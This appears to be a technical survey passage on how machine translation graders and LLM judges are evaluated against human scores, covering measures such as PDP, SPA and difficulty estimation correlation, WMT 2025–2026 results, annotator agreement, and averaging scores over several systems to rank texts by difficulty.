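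In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) ran the sentinels alongside 23 other metrics on the WMT 2024 data. The sentinels were trained on direct assessments and MQM scores collected between 2017 and 2022. The table shows some of the English-to-German results. Global Pearson is an ordinary linear correlation without grouping, acc_eq groups by item, and the last column is a newer measure explained below. BLEU is an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation.

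| Grader | Global Pearson | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.459 | 0.530 | 0.443 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.229 | 0.467 | 0.288 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.431 | 0.151 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.306 | 0.517 | 0.223 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.262 | 0.429 | 0.000 |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0.246 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

Under Global Pearson, the source-only sentinel ranked 13th of 26, ahead of COMETKiwi. It ranked 14th for English to Spanish and 20th for Japanese to Chinese. A model that has never seen a translation can therefore achieve a respectable correlation without grouping. The sentinel ranked last or close to last under both measures that compare translations of the same text.

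The translation-only sentinel is harder to interpret. It came sixth under acc_eq, again ahead of COMETKiwi. Dilanni and Deutsch suspect that it mainly detects problems of fluency and style, which a reader can often spot without the source. Under Global Pearson, it may also be estimating difficulty from the source's length and subject, which the translation reveals. Under PDP, it fell to 16th for English to German but rose from tenth to seventh for English to Spanish. Dilanni and Deutsch trust the Spanish ranking less because so many of the translations were perfect.

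The source-only sentinel guesses translation quality from the source text alone, which is the task in difficulty estimation, and Proietti and colleagues later retrained the model as a difficulty predictor. It is also a useful baseline for judging a grader. If the grader's DEC is no higher than that of a source-only model, reading the translations has not improved the ranking, and the project could have skipped producing them.

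Perrella and two other co-authors have since tried the same idea on tests of error marking. They took error marks made by LLM judges and stretched each one by a few characters on both sides, which should make the marking worse. The stretched marks scored better under a common rule that accepts any overlap with a human mark, and the researchers advise against that rule.

### Pairwise difference Pearson

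Dilanni and Deutsch propose pairwise difference Pearson (PDP) for testing graders on single segments. For each text and each pair of systems, it takes the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the grader's two scores. It then pools the differences from all texts and computes one Pearson correlation. It includes each difference twice, once with each sign, so the order of the systems doesn't matter.

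The differences (system 1 minus system 2) for texts A to D are 5, −2, −5 and 10 in the human scores, and 5, −5, −4 and 5 in the grader's. Because every value appears with both signs, the means are zero and the correlation simplifies to

PDP = Σ(human difference × grader difference) / √(Σ(human difference)² × Σ(grader difference)²) = 105/√(154 × 91) = 0.89.

Global Pearson is −0.63 for the same grader and 0.93 for the source-only estimator. The estimator's differences are all zero, so its PDP is undefined. Dilanni and Deutsch set PDP to 0 in such cases.

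Subtracting one system's score from another's on the same text removes the text's average difficulty. Let the human score be h_ij = a_j + u_ij, where a_j is how well text j translates on average and u_ij is how far system i departs from that average. The difference between systems 1 and 2 on text j is (a_j + u_1j) − (a_j + u_2j) = u_1j − u_2j, so a_j cancels. Anything the grader adds to or subtracts from all translations of a text also cancels. Dilanni and Deutsch confirmed this by adding a random amount to all the scores of each segment. PDP and the two measures that group by item stayed the same, and only Global Pearson fell.

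They also prove that the Pearson correlation of two lists of scores equals the correlation of all pairwise differences within the lists. Global Pearson therefore includes the differences that PDP uses, but they make up only 1/M of the total, where M is the number of segments. The WMT 2024 data have between 722 and 998 segments per language pair, so more than 99.8 percent of the comparisons in Global Pearson are between translations of different texts. This makes Global Pearson closer to a test of difficulty than its usual purpose suggests, though it also includes differences between systems, which DEC excludes.

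Difficulty does not cancel completely, because it still affects how much each text counts. Systems usually differ little on an easy text and more on a hard one. In the example, D contributes 100 of the 154 in the sum of squared human differences, so the result depends mostly on whether the grader gets D right. A grader that is accurate on hard texts and unreliable on easy ones could have a good PDP, but that would not show whether its scores identify which texts are hard.

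Large errors dominate PDP for the same reason. To see which errors affect each measure, Dilanni and Deutsch created artificial graders that each scored translations using only the human-marked errors of one type. One used the 39 "non-translations" in the English-to-German data, outputs so bad that raters gave them the maximum penalty of 25. Its PDP was 0.459, higher than that of any real metric in the comparison. Another used the 1,884 punctuation errors, most of which carry a tiny penalty. Its PDP was 0.038, but its acc_eq was the third highest among the artificial graders. It helps to look at the worst translations, and perhaps cap their penalties, before relying heavily on a PDP.

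One advantage of PDP over acc_eq is that it ranks human judgement higher. WMT 2023 had two further rounds of human scores for English to German. When treated as metrics, these came first and second under PDP but fifth and eighth under acc_eq, behind several automatic metrics.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Many published results for graders concern whole systems. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that a grader puts in the same order as the human raters, based on average scores. It treats a near-tie and a clear win alike. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) compares degrees of confidence instead:

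SPA = 1 − the average, over all pairs of systems, of |p_h − p_g|.

The value p_h comes from a permutation test on the human scores. The test repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen texts, and p_h is the share of these shuffles in which the first system leads by at least as much as it did in the original scores. The same test on the grader's scores gives p_g.

With four texts there are 16 possible shuffles. In the human scores, System 1 leads by 2 points on average, and 6 of the 16 shuffles give it a lead at least that large, so p_h = 0.375. In the grader's scores, it leads by 0.25 points on average, and 8 of the shuffles give it a lead at least that large, so p_g = 0.5. SPA is 1 − |0.375 − 0.5| = 0.875. The grader ranked the texts nearly backwards, yet it does well on SPA too, because both systems translated the same texts and its errors about difficulty cancel out when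 the systems are compared.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced SPA and found it more stable than pairwise accuracy when there were fewer systems or fewer human scores. SPA also separated more metrics from one another, and WMT adopted it in 2024 as its official measure for system rankings. A newer alternative, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), estimates how much human scoring a grader can save when it supplements human raters in comparing two systems. The saving is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. For the example it is about 85 percent, though four texts are far too few to establish that figure. Like SPA, this measure does not show whether a score tracks difficulty, because a large saving would be compatible with a DEC of −0.5.

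The choice of systems also affects these results. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) splits the MQM penalty into adequacy (whether the translation conveys the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well). If the systems in a test differ mostly in adequacy, graders that are sensitive to meaning rank highest. The balance between adequacy and fluency differences shifts considerably between years and language pairs. The paper measures this balance as the variance of the systems' adequacy scores divided by the sum of the adequacy and fluency variances, and weights the systems unequally to reach whatever balance a user wants.

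DEC compares texts, whereas SPA compares systems. If the test texts differ mostly in length, a grader that gives long texts low scores will have a high DEC but may be useless for ranking 10,000 product descriptions of about 50 words each. Computing DEC separately for texts of similar length, and for each kind of writing, shows how much agreement remains without those differences. Each group needs enough texts for the standard errors given above, so this takes more human scores than computing a single overall DEC.

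## How closely current graders agree with people

Much of the public evidence about graders comes from WMT, which runs yearly competitions for both translation systems and graders. Graders and human raters score the same translations, and the organisers measure how well their scores agree. LLM judges ranked translation systems well in both 2025 and 2026. They did poorly on single segments in 2025 but came first in 2026, though changes in the test may explain part of the difference.

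### WMT 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 graders on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. Twelve were general-purpose LLMs, which the organisers prompted with a single template containing no worked examples or reference translation. The table shows averages for the 14 pairs that had references. SPA measures how well a grader ranks systems, and acc_eq measures how well it ranks translations of the same text.

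| Grader | Type | Uses a reference | SPA | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge (OpenAI o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | LLM judge, ten runs | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to reference | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Similarity to reference | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
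| COMET-22 | Trained model | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Trained model | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel, translation only | Trained model | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained model | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The graders that agreed best with people on individual segments were YiSi-1, which compares the meanings of the words in the translation and the reference, and chrF, which counts the character sequences the two texts share. Neither was trained on human quality scores. GPT-4.1 was the best grader at ranking systems, but on segments it scored slightly below the sentinel model that takes only the translation as input.

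Ties probably account for part of this weakness. The raters set most scores with a slider from 0 to 100, so they could separate two translations by a few points. A judge that gives both 95 gets the pair wrong, and tie calibration cannot separate them. GEMBA-MQM V2, whose averaged scores tie less often, did better on segments than GPT-4.1 (0.533 against 0.489), even though it uses a smaller model. Its prompt is also different, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

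The organisers had not expected such simple metrics to do so well. They suggest that harder texts, fewer and longer segments, and a wider range of languages may have contributed. Developers sometimes tune a translation system to score well on a particular metric, so the organisers also checked whether this had distorted the results. When they excluded the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. Anyone measuring difficulty should therefore avoid grading a system with a metric its developers used in training.

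YiSi-1 and chrF need reference translations, and they are less reliable when the references are poor. In three language pairs, human raters placed the reference well below the best machine translations. The average SPA of both metrics was about 0.15 lower in those pairs than in the five where the reference came first. For English to Italian and English to Maasai, which had no references, GPT-4.1 and MetricX-25 had similar segment-level agreement with human raters, at 0.496 and 0.514.

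### WMT 2026

In 2026 the best LLM judges also led at the segment level. *Hy-MT3* reprints part of the results table from the organisers' findings, with results averaged over eight language pairs. PDP, the segment-level measure, takes the differences in score between translations of the same text and correlates the human differences with the automatic ones. The last column adds the 2025 SPA for graders that took part in both years.

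| Grader | Uses a reference | PDP 2026 | SPA 2026 | SPA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | – |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.709 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.789 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | – |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No | 0.510 | 0.884 | – |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.526 |

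Someone without reference translations would mainly compare Gemini 3.6 Flash with COMETKiwi-22. Gemini accounts for about 54 percent of the variation in human score differences and COMETKiwi-22 for about 18 percent, calculated by squaring each grader's PDP. But COMETKiwi-22 was already four years old, and the reprinted table has no recent trained QE model. MetricX-25-QE beat COMETKiwi-22 in 2025, so the gap between LLM judges and the best trained models is probably smaller than the gap between these two.

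An LLM judge also needs to be built on a good model. In the Tencent team's table, the judge that used Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, had a lower PDP than chrF, COMET-22 and xCOMET-XXL. This contradicts the team's statement that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics.

Prompt design made less difference. TransRubric, Tencent's own judge, checks a translation against a rubric, records the type and severity of each problem, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it had a PDP of 0.744 and an SPA of 0.920. It scored 0.008 higher on segments and 0.004 lower on systems than the official entry that used the same model. The official entrants had to submit their scores by 2 August, before the human ratings were complete, whereas Tencent apparently tested TransRubric afterwards. The small lead on segments is therefore weak evidence that the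 rubric helps, though the list of problems may still be useful for finding out why a text scored badly.

### Why the two years cannot be subtracted

The best SPA rose from 0.849 in 2025 to 0.924 in 2026, but a change in the test could account for the LLM judges' gain. COMET-22, COMETKiwi-22 and chrF are fixed programs, and their SPA rose even more, by 0.153, 0.198 and 0.101 respectively. The LLMs may also have improved, since scores near the top have less room to rise.

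The language pairs, translation systems and reference translations all changed between the 2025 and 2026 tests. Only four of the eight language pairs in the 2026 table were also in the 2025 test: Czech to German, and English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic. According to WMT, the other four are Czech to Vietnamese, Chinese to Japanese, and English to Indonesian and Northern Sámi. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, while the 2026 references started as machine translations.

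The human scores probably became more consistent as well. Most of the 2025 scores came from ESA, which shows raters one translation at a time, while the 2026 scores came from contrastive ESA (cESA), which shows three together. In a small English-to-Japanese trial, Zouhar and colleagues found that the new instructions and scale reduced the average gap between two raters from 15.9 to 13.4 points, even when raters saw one translation at a time. Showing the translations together also has the same rater score all of them, so that person's strictness cancels out of the differences. Less noise in the human scores raises the measured agreement of every grader. Garland and Berger could not predict how the new protocol would shift the scores, so they wanted a prompt that would still work if the cut-off changed.

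The segment measures are on different scales, since acc_eq is a share of pairs and PDP is a correlation. They can also rank the same two graders in opposite orders. For example, a rater might give three translations of a text 90, 85 and 20, while an LLM judge gives them 95, 95 and 30 and a string-matching metric gives them 62, 58 and 55.

| Grader | Scores | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 95, 95, 30 | 0.67 | 0.998 |
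| String-matching metric | 62, 58, 55 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The metric puts every pair in the right order, while the judge misses one pair because it gives both translations the same score. PDP favours the judge because the judge's scores show how much worse the third translation is. Part of the LLM judges' rise at the segment level may therefore come from the switch to PDP. Anyone can check this by computing PDP on the 2025 scores, which WMT has released.

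### Steady scores and correct scores

The Tencent team also ran TransRubric ten times on each of the 651 translations that its ten annotators had scored. For this test, each TransRubric score was the average of scores from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. TransRubric's ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the annotators' scores.

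The judge scored the same translations repeatedly, while each person scored a translation only once, so the human figure also includes lasting differences in strictness between people. A closer comparison is with one rater who scores the same translation twice. In the trials by Zouhar and colleagues, those two scores differed by 5.5 to 14.1 points on average, depending on the rating team and the number of translations on the screen. Two runs of TransRubric would differ by about 4 points. The judge is still more consistent, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

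A steady judge can still be wrong. One that gave every translation 80 would never vary, and its scores would be useless. To see how repetition affects accuracy, let a grader's error on a translation be b + e, where b is the same on every run and e is random with a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error after averaging k runs is

b² + σ²/k.

Suppose b is 10 points and σ is 3.3. The typical error, the square root of this formula, is 10.5 points after one run and 10.1 after ten, so nine extra runs barely reduce it. Ten people with a σ of 15.6 and no shared bias would have a typical error of 4.9 points. Their average would be about twice as accurate as the judge's, even though each person's scores vary far more.

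Tencent tested accuracy separately by comparing pairs of translations of the same text. The 651 translations came from 217 source texts, three for each, which gives 651 pairs. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and Tencent used the average of the revised scores to decide which translation in each pair was better. TransRubric agreed with this standard on 59.9 percent of the pairs, and the average annotator on 54.7 percent. Three of the ten annotators did better than TransRubric, the best with 61.3 percent. The standard error of each percentage is about 2 points, so the test cannot show whether TransRubric is more or less accurate than the best annotators.

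The Tencent team points out that the standard may favour the annotators, because it contains their scores. The low percentages suggest that many of the translations were close in quality. Before the experts' revisions, an average of ten such scores would have an error of about 5 points, so the standard probably ranks some close pairs in the wrong order. The result is good evidence that this judge can replace a typical annotator in choosing between translations into Chinese or English, but weaker evidence that either of them chooses well.

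### Disagreement among annotators

A study from Apple covers many more languages and finds that LLMs and people both struggle. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − D_o/D_e.

D_o is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same translation, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for agreement by chance, and negative when raters systematically disagree. By a common convention, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667.

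The data were MQM scores for 70 language pairs, MQM scores from WMT 2023, and ESA scores from WMT 2025. Each translation had scores from two or three rounds of human annotation. The team replaced one human round at a time with an LLM's scores, recalculated alpha (a measure of agreement), and averaged the results. Alpha was below 0.667 almost everywhere, both between people and between people and LLMs.

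The team tested 44 combinations of language pair and text type in the WMT 2025 data. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other in 20 of them, and significantly more in 8. For Qwen3.5-397B, one of the two models behind TransRubric in the annotator test, the figures were 23 and 6. This is consistent with Tencent's result, because choosing the better of two translations is a different task from matching a person's score. The models in the Apple study are also older than the leading judges of WMT 2026, which may agree with people better.

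When an LLM agrees with human scorers more than they agree with each other, the reason may be that the scorers hardly agree. For translation between two languages other than English, where human agreement was unusually low, three of the four LLMs matched people's MQM scores better than people matched each other's. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, human agreement was close to zero or negative. Gemini agreed far more with one round of human scores than with the other, which suggests that one round was faulty. Comparing a judge with each round separately is an easy way to check human scores before using them to test a difficulty ranking.

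High agreement can also mislead. The raters' correlation of 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic, mentioned earlier, seems to come mostly from one easy decision. Almaghout and her co-authors estimate that 60 percent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the raters scored those zero. The LLMs were told to do the same but gave them high scores, so their alpha was negative.

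People also differ over which words are wrong. At WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared two raters' error marks character by character, and the average F1 was 47 percent. The best automatic grader reached 13 percent. But for English to Japanese and English to Chinese, the second rater's F1 was about 12 percent, little better than the best grader's 10 and 9 percent.

Agreement is lower on minor errors than on major ones. In the Apple team's WMT 2023 data, the F1 between people was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Between LLMs and people, it was 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors and 0.12 to 0.17 for minor ones. An LLM judge should therefore be better at picking out texts with serious mistranslations than at ranking texts whose translations have only minor errors.

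People agree more when they compare translations than when they score them. For the benchmark in Gao, Yang and colleagues' *FiRE* (2026), three annotators compared about 1,600 pairs of translations for each of two language pairs, and could call a tie. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for overall quality in English to Chinese and 0.75 in Russian to Chinese. For style, it was lower, at 0.57 and 0.62. The team thinks that comparing two translations on a stated criterion is simpler than giving an absolute score. The low correlation between raters for English to Chinese at WMT 2025, mentioned earlier, fits that explanation because those raters gave absolute scores, though correlation and kappa are on different scales.

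FiRE also used LLM judges, which compared two translations for faithfulness, fluency and style before the three decisions were combined. This method matched the annotators' choices better than trained scoring models or LLM judges that list errors. However, percentages of matching choices cannot be compared with PDP or alpha, and the method cannot measure difficulty directly because it does not give each translation a score that is comparable across texts.

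The choice of human protocol affects the results too. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) ranked systems using several protocols and automatic metrics, and the rankings were inconsistent. It notes that ESA and MQM both put most weight on preserving the meaning. A grader that agrees closely with ESA scores may therefore be of little use for identifying which texts are hard to translate with the right tone.

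### Agreement about translations and agreement about texts

Almost all of these results, including Tencent's accuracy test and the FiRE benchmark, come from comparing translations of the same texts, so they do not show whether a grader ranks texts correctly by difficulty. Some new graders no longer score each translation separately. The metric in *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) predicts how much better one translation of a source is than another, so it does not estimate how well the text translates in general.

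The Apple study comes closer to testing difficulty. Its alpha pools the translations of many texts, so a judge that scores hard texts too high will lower it. But alpha also falls when raters differ in strictness, which doesn't matter for a ranking. If one rater gives four texts 60, 70, 80 and 90, and another gives them 40, 50, 60 and 70, they agree on the order, but alpha is 0.22. Low alphas therefore don't rule out a useful difficulty ranking. Pooling also mixes differences between texts with differences between systems, as Global Pearson does.

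The choice of texts also limits the evidence. In 2025, WMT first selected texts that a model predicted to be hard, then had people score only the half that the systems had translated most differently. Zouhar and colleagues note that short, easy texts tend to get similar translations, so this second step probably removed many of the remaining easy texts. Texts are usually harder to rank within such a narrow range than in an ordinary collection, which may include both greetings and contracts. A grader's agreement with people on the WMT texts may therefore understate its agreement with them on an ordinary collection.

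The difficulty estimation correlation (DEC) groups scores by system, but neither the WMT 2025 averages nor the 2026 results in *Hy-MT3* do. The DEC could be calculated from the public 2025 data, which include human and automatic scores for each system's translations of the same texts. Until someone reports those results, a grader's place in the WMT rankings is a poor guide to its value for measuring difficulty. For example, the source-only sentinel finished last of 45 graders in the 2025 averages, although WMT had chosen its texts with a difficulty estimator from the same research.

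## Averaging the scores of several translation systems

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* includes a test that groups scores by system, so its results show how well automatic scores rank texts. Proietti and colleagues applied this test to the artificial crowd, which averages the automatic scores of several systems' translations.

### The procedure

Building a crowd takes up to five steps.

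1. Choose systems that differ in design, size and training data. Proietti and colleagues used three LLMs with 27 to 111 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Command A) and NLLB-MoE, a 54-billion-parameter model built only for translation.
2. Have every system translate every text into each target language.
3. Score each translation with a QE model. The team did this twice, once with xCOMET and once with MetricX-24, to compare the two.
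4. Average each text's scores over the systems. This gives one ranking for each target language.
5. If the project needs a single ranking, average again over the languages. Anyone building a test set that uses the same source texts for every language has to do this.

Suppose four systems translate three texts into German, and a QE model scores the results from 0 to 100.

| Text | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | Average |
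|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery notice | 92 | 90 | 94 | 88 | 91 |
| Football headline | 70 | 62 | 74 | 58 | 66 |
| Contract clause | 85 | 88 | 83 | 40 | 74 |

The headline is the hardest text by average score. System 4's scores alone would have ranked the contract clause hardest, because that system left out half of the sentence. This failure still lowers the clause's average by 11 points, from the other three systems' average of 85. The median of the four scores is 84, so the failure barely affects it. The median therefore suits someone who regards such failures as accidents, but the average is more useful to anyone who will have to pay for correcting them.

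Averaging over languages can change the order again. If the notice, the headline and the clause average 80, 70 and 50 in Japanese, their averages over both languages are 85.5, 68 and 62. The clause is the hardest text overall, although the headline is still the hardest to translate into German. The Japanese scores have more influence on the order because they vary more. Converting each language's scores to ranks before averaging would give both languages equal weight.

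Missing scores can also distort the ranking. If system 4 returned nothing for the headline and the software skipped the missing score, the headline's average would rise from 66 to 69 because it would no longer include the weakest system. When every system translates every text, differences in the systems' overall quality shift all the texts' averages equally and don't change their order.

Researchers still use the procedure. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a method that rewrites texts until a source-only predictor rates them as hard. To check the result, three systems (NLLB-200-3.3B, TranslateGemma-27b and Gemini 3 Flash) translated the texts, and automatic metrics and people judged the translations, because using the same predictor again would have been circular. The automatic scores in such a check may be less independent of the predictor than they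 seem, because QE models and source-only predictors often learn from the same WMT scores.

### What averaging removes

Let each automatic score contain an error with variance s², and let the errors on any two translations of the same text have correlation r. The sum of k errors then has variance ks² + k(k − 1)rs². Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/k).

| Correlation r | 1 system | 4 systems | 16 systems | Limit |
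|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s² | 0.25s² | 0.06s² | 0 |
| 0.5 | s² | 0.625s² | 0.53s² | 0.5s² |
| 0.8 | s² | 0.85s² | 0.81s² | 0.8s² |

If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of r = 0.5, averaging four systems reduces a typical error of 10 points to 7.9, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 7.3. Adding more systems can never reduce it below 7.1. Averaging four such systems reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.6 systems with independent errors would.

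The value of r depends on where the errors come from. If the grader's error is g + u, where g is the same for every translation of a text and u differs between translations, then r is the variance of g divided by the total variance of the error. A QE model that scores slang too low marks down all four translations of a chat message, and this error is part of g. If the model misses a wrong number in one of them, that error is part of u. Averaging over more systems reduces only the u part of the error.

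Systems also share mistakes, partly because they learn from similar web text. If all four mistranslate an idiom, all their scores fall, and the low average is correct because the text is hard for current systems. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the systems or the grader caused the drop, so someone has to read a sample of the translations.

A second automatic grader might reduce g if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tried a version of this in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, which studies which texts people should score when they cannot score them all. They picked the texts with the lowest average automatic scores and checked whether the systems ranked the same on these texts as on the full test set. Soft pairwise accuracy was 92.6 percent both with MetricX-23 alone and when they combined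 its ranking of the texts with xCOMET's. Both metrics were trained on similar human scores, so they may share many errors. An LLM judge might add more, though its errors could also overlap with theirs.

Averaging should at least remove the effect of weaknesses peculiar to one system. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, show how large this effect can be. They had an LLM revise a text ten times to make a chosen system fail, then kept the version with the lowest automatic score. Gemma 3 averaged 54.6 out of 100 on texts written to make it fail, but between 64.9 and 68.9 on texts written to make three other systems fail. On ordinary WMT texts it averaged 89.3.

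The team also selected texts by their average score over four systems, then tested a fifth system, o4-mini, on them. They concluded that averaging captures a more general kind of difficulty, but the evidence is mixed. The table compares o4-mini's score on these texts with its mean score on texts chosen for one system at a time.

| How the LLM produced the texts | Aimed at one system | Aimed at four systems |
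|---|---|---|
| Ten revisions, inventing the first text | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Ten revisions of an existing text | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Ten new texts, without seeing translations | 83.0 | 79.1 |

The last row is the closest to ranking existing texts, because it uses the scores only to pick the hardest of ten. It is also the only row with a clear gain. However, the same graders picked the texts and scored o4-mini's translations. If they give low scores to a certain kind of text whichever system translates it, selecting by the average would pick more of that text, and o4-mini's score would fall even if its translations were no worse.

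### From exam questions to source texts

The artificial crowd comes from item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models for educational testing. IRT explains each answer in an exam by the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from the answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

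p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. If the ability is 1 higher, the chance is 73 percent.

Fitting such a model usually takes hundreds of students, and few people will answer thousands of questions. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, replaced the students with neural networks. They trained 1,000 networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 1,000 more to judge whether a film review is positive. To vary the networks' ability, they gave each one a random part of the training data and replaced some correct labels with wrong ones.

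They then compared the resulting difficulties with those from 1,000 people. The rank correlation was 0.41 for the sentence pairs and 0.33 for the reviews. With a more complex type of network, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.39. Some items were easy for one group and hard for the other. The easiest sentence pair for the networks was a contradiction between dogs playing in snow and a cat asleep on the floor, but many people thought the two sentences were merely unrelated. A review that recommended a film just by naming Anthony Hopkins was easy for people and hard for the networks, probably because it contained no words of praise.

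Two papers from 2021 applied similar ideas to translation. In *Difficulty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured the difficulty of single words. For each word in a reference translation, they found the most similar word in each system's output, averaged the similarities over the systems, and subtracted the average from 1. If the best matches for "cat" in four outputs have similarities of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, its difficulty is 0.25. Giving difficult words more weight raised one metric's correlation with human judgement from 0.20 to 0.97 on the six best English-to-German systems of 2019. Six systems are too few to establish the size of the gain.

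The second paper, *Variance-Aware Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), looked at whole sentences and kept those on which the systems' scores differed most, measured by standard deviation. In the German example, the standard deviation is 20 for the contract clause and 6 for the headline, so this rule would choose the clause even though the headline has the lower average. For most language pairs, the rule removed many long sentences. Zhan and colleagues suggest that these were so hard that all systems translated them about equally badly. A hard text may therefore be useless for finding the better system.

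Zouhar and colleagues, studying which texts people should score, tried both rules with crowds of four systems and tested the choices on the remaining systems. Soft pairwise accuracy was 92.0 percent when they chose texts by lowest average, 92.5 percent by largest spread, and 91.8 percent at random, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 for the random choice. They advise against choosing by lowest average, partly because it puts the systems in the crowd at a disadvantage.

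### How IRT difficulty differs from an average

IRT models for continuous scores have existed since 1973, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and researchers have fitted several to automatic scores. This counters the view of Proietti and colleagues that IRT is inapplicable to translation because translation scores are continuous, whereas exam answers are right or wrong.

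The simplest of these gives the same ranking as an average. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, estimate the difficulty of a text as

b = ln((1 − p)/p),

where p is the text's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. For the headline, the clause and the notice in the German example, b is −0.66, −1.05 and −2.31, which is the same order as before. The formula only changes the distances. A rise in the average from 90 to 95 changes b almost four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55.

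Lalor and colleagues report that the difficulties they estimated with item response theory (IRT) differed slightly from the percentage of networks that answered correctly, and they attribute this to which questions each network got right. But in the Rasch model, two questions with the same number of correct answers have the same difficulty if every network answered every question, so the difference more likely comes from their approximate fitting method. The Rasch model is more useful when some translations are missing, because it accounts for which systems translated each text.

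A more flexible model can produce a very different ranking. The one that Zouhar and colleagues fitted for their study of text selection predicts the score of a system with ability θ as

c/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the difficulty, a is how sharply the text separates weak systems from strong ones, and c is the highest score that any system can reach. The next table shows this model's predictions for two invented texts. Both texts have a = 2, and the four systems have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

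| Text | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | Average | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled transcript | 57 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 | −3.0 | 0.6 |
| Tax regulation | 10 | 44 | 85 | 98 | 59 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

The averages are equal, but the transcript's estimated difficulty is much lower. Even the weakest system scores close to the ceiling of 60, so the model attributes the low scores to the ceiling rather than to difficulty. Someone looking for badly translated texts would miss the transcript if they ranked by b alone. Checking c could help them find it, and could also help with removing damaged source texts from a test set.

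With only four scores per text, noise can easily distort the estimates of a, b and c. The plain average is therefore safer for a small crowd, and it also matches the definition of difficulty as expected quality. Even with a larger crowd, IRT has no separate term for the grader's mistakes, so if a QE model wrongly gives low scores to every translation of a text, the text's estimated difficulty rises. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* also cautions that IRT estimates do not automatically hold for a different group of respondents, such as next year's translation systems.

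### The test on WMT 2024

Proietti and colleagues tested their crowd against two sets of human scores. The ESA scores cover nine language pairs, eight of them from English. Most pairs have 634 source texts, each with 11 to 16 translations. The MQM scores cover three language pairs, with 486 to 622 texts and 15 to 19 translations of each. The QE models scored the crowd's own translations, not the ones that people had scored.

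The team also measured how much worse the crowd performs because it uses other systems' translations. In the "true crowd", the QE model scores the same translation that the human rater scored. Despite the name, this is ordinary quality estimation, with no averaging over systems. The oracles average the human scores. The table gives the difficulty estimation correlation (DEC) for each method.

| Method | ESA | MQM |
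|---|---|---|
| Average human score for each language | 0.301 | 0.430 |
| Average human score over all languages | 0.224 | 0.404 |
| True crowd, xCOMET | 0.221 | 0.278 |
| True crowd, MetricX | 0.207 | 0.248 |
| Best source-only predictor | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Artificial crowd, xCOMET | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Artificial crowd, MetricX | 0.166 | 0.185 |
| Text length | 0.121 | 0.222 |
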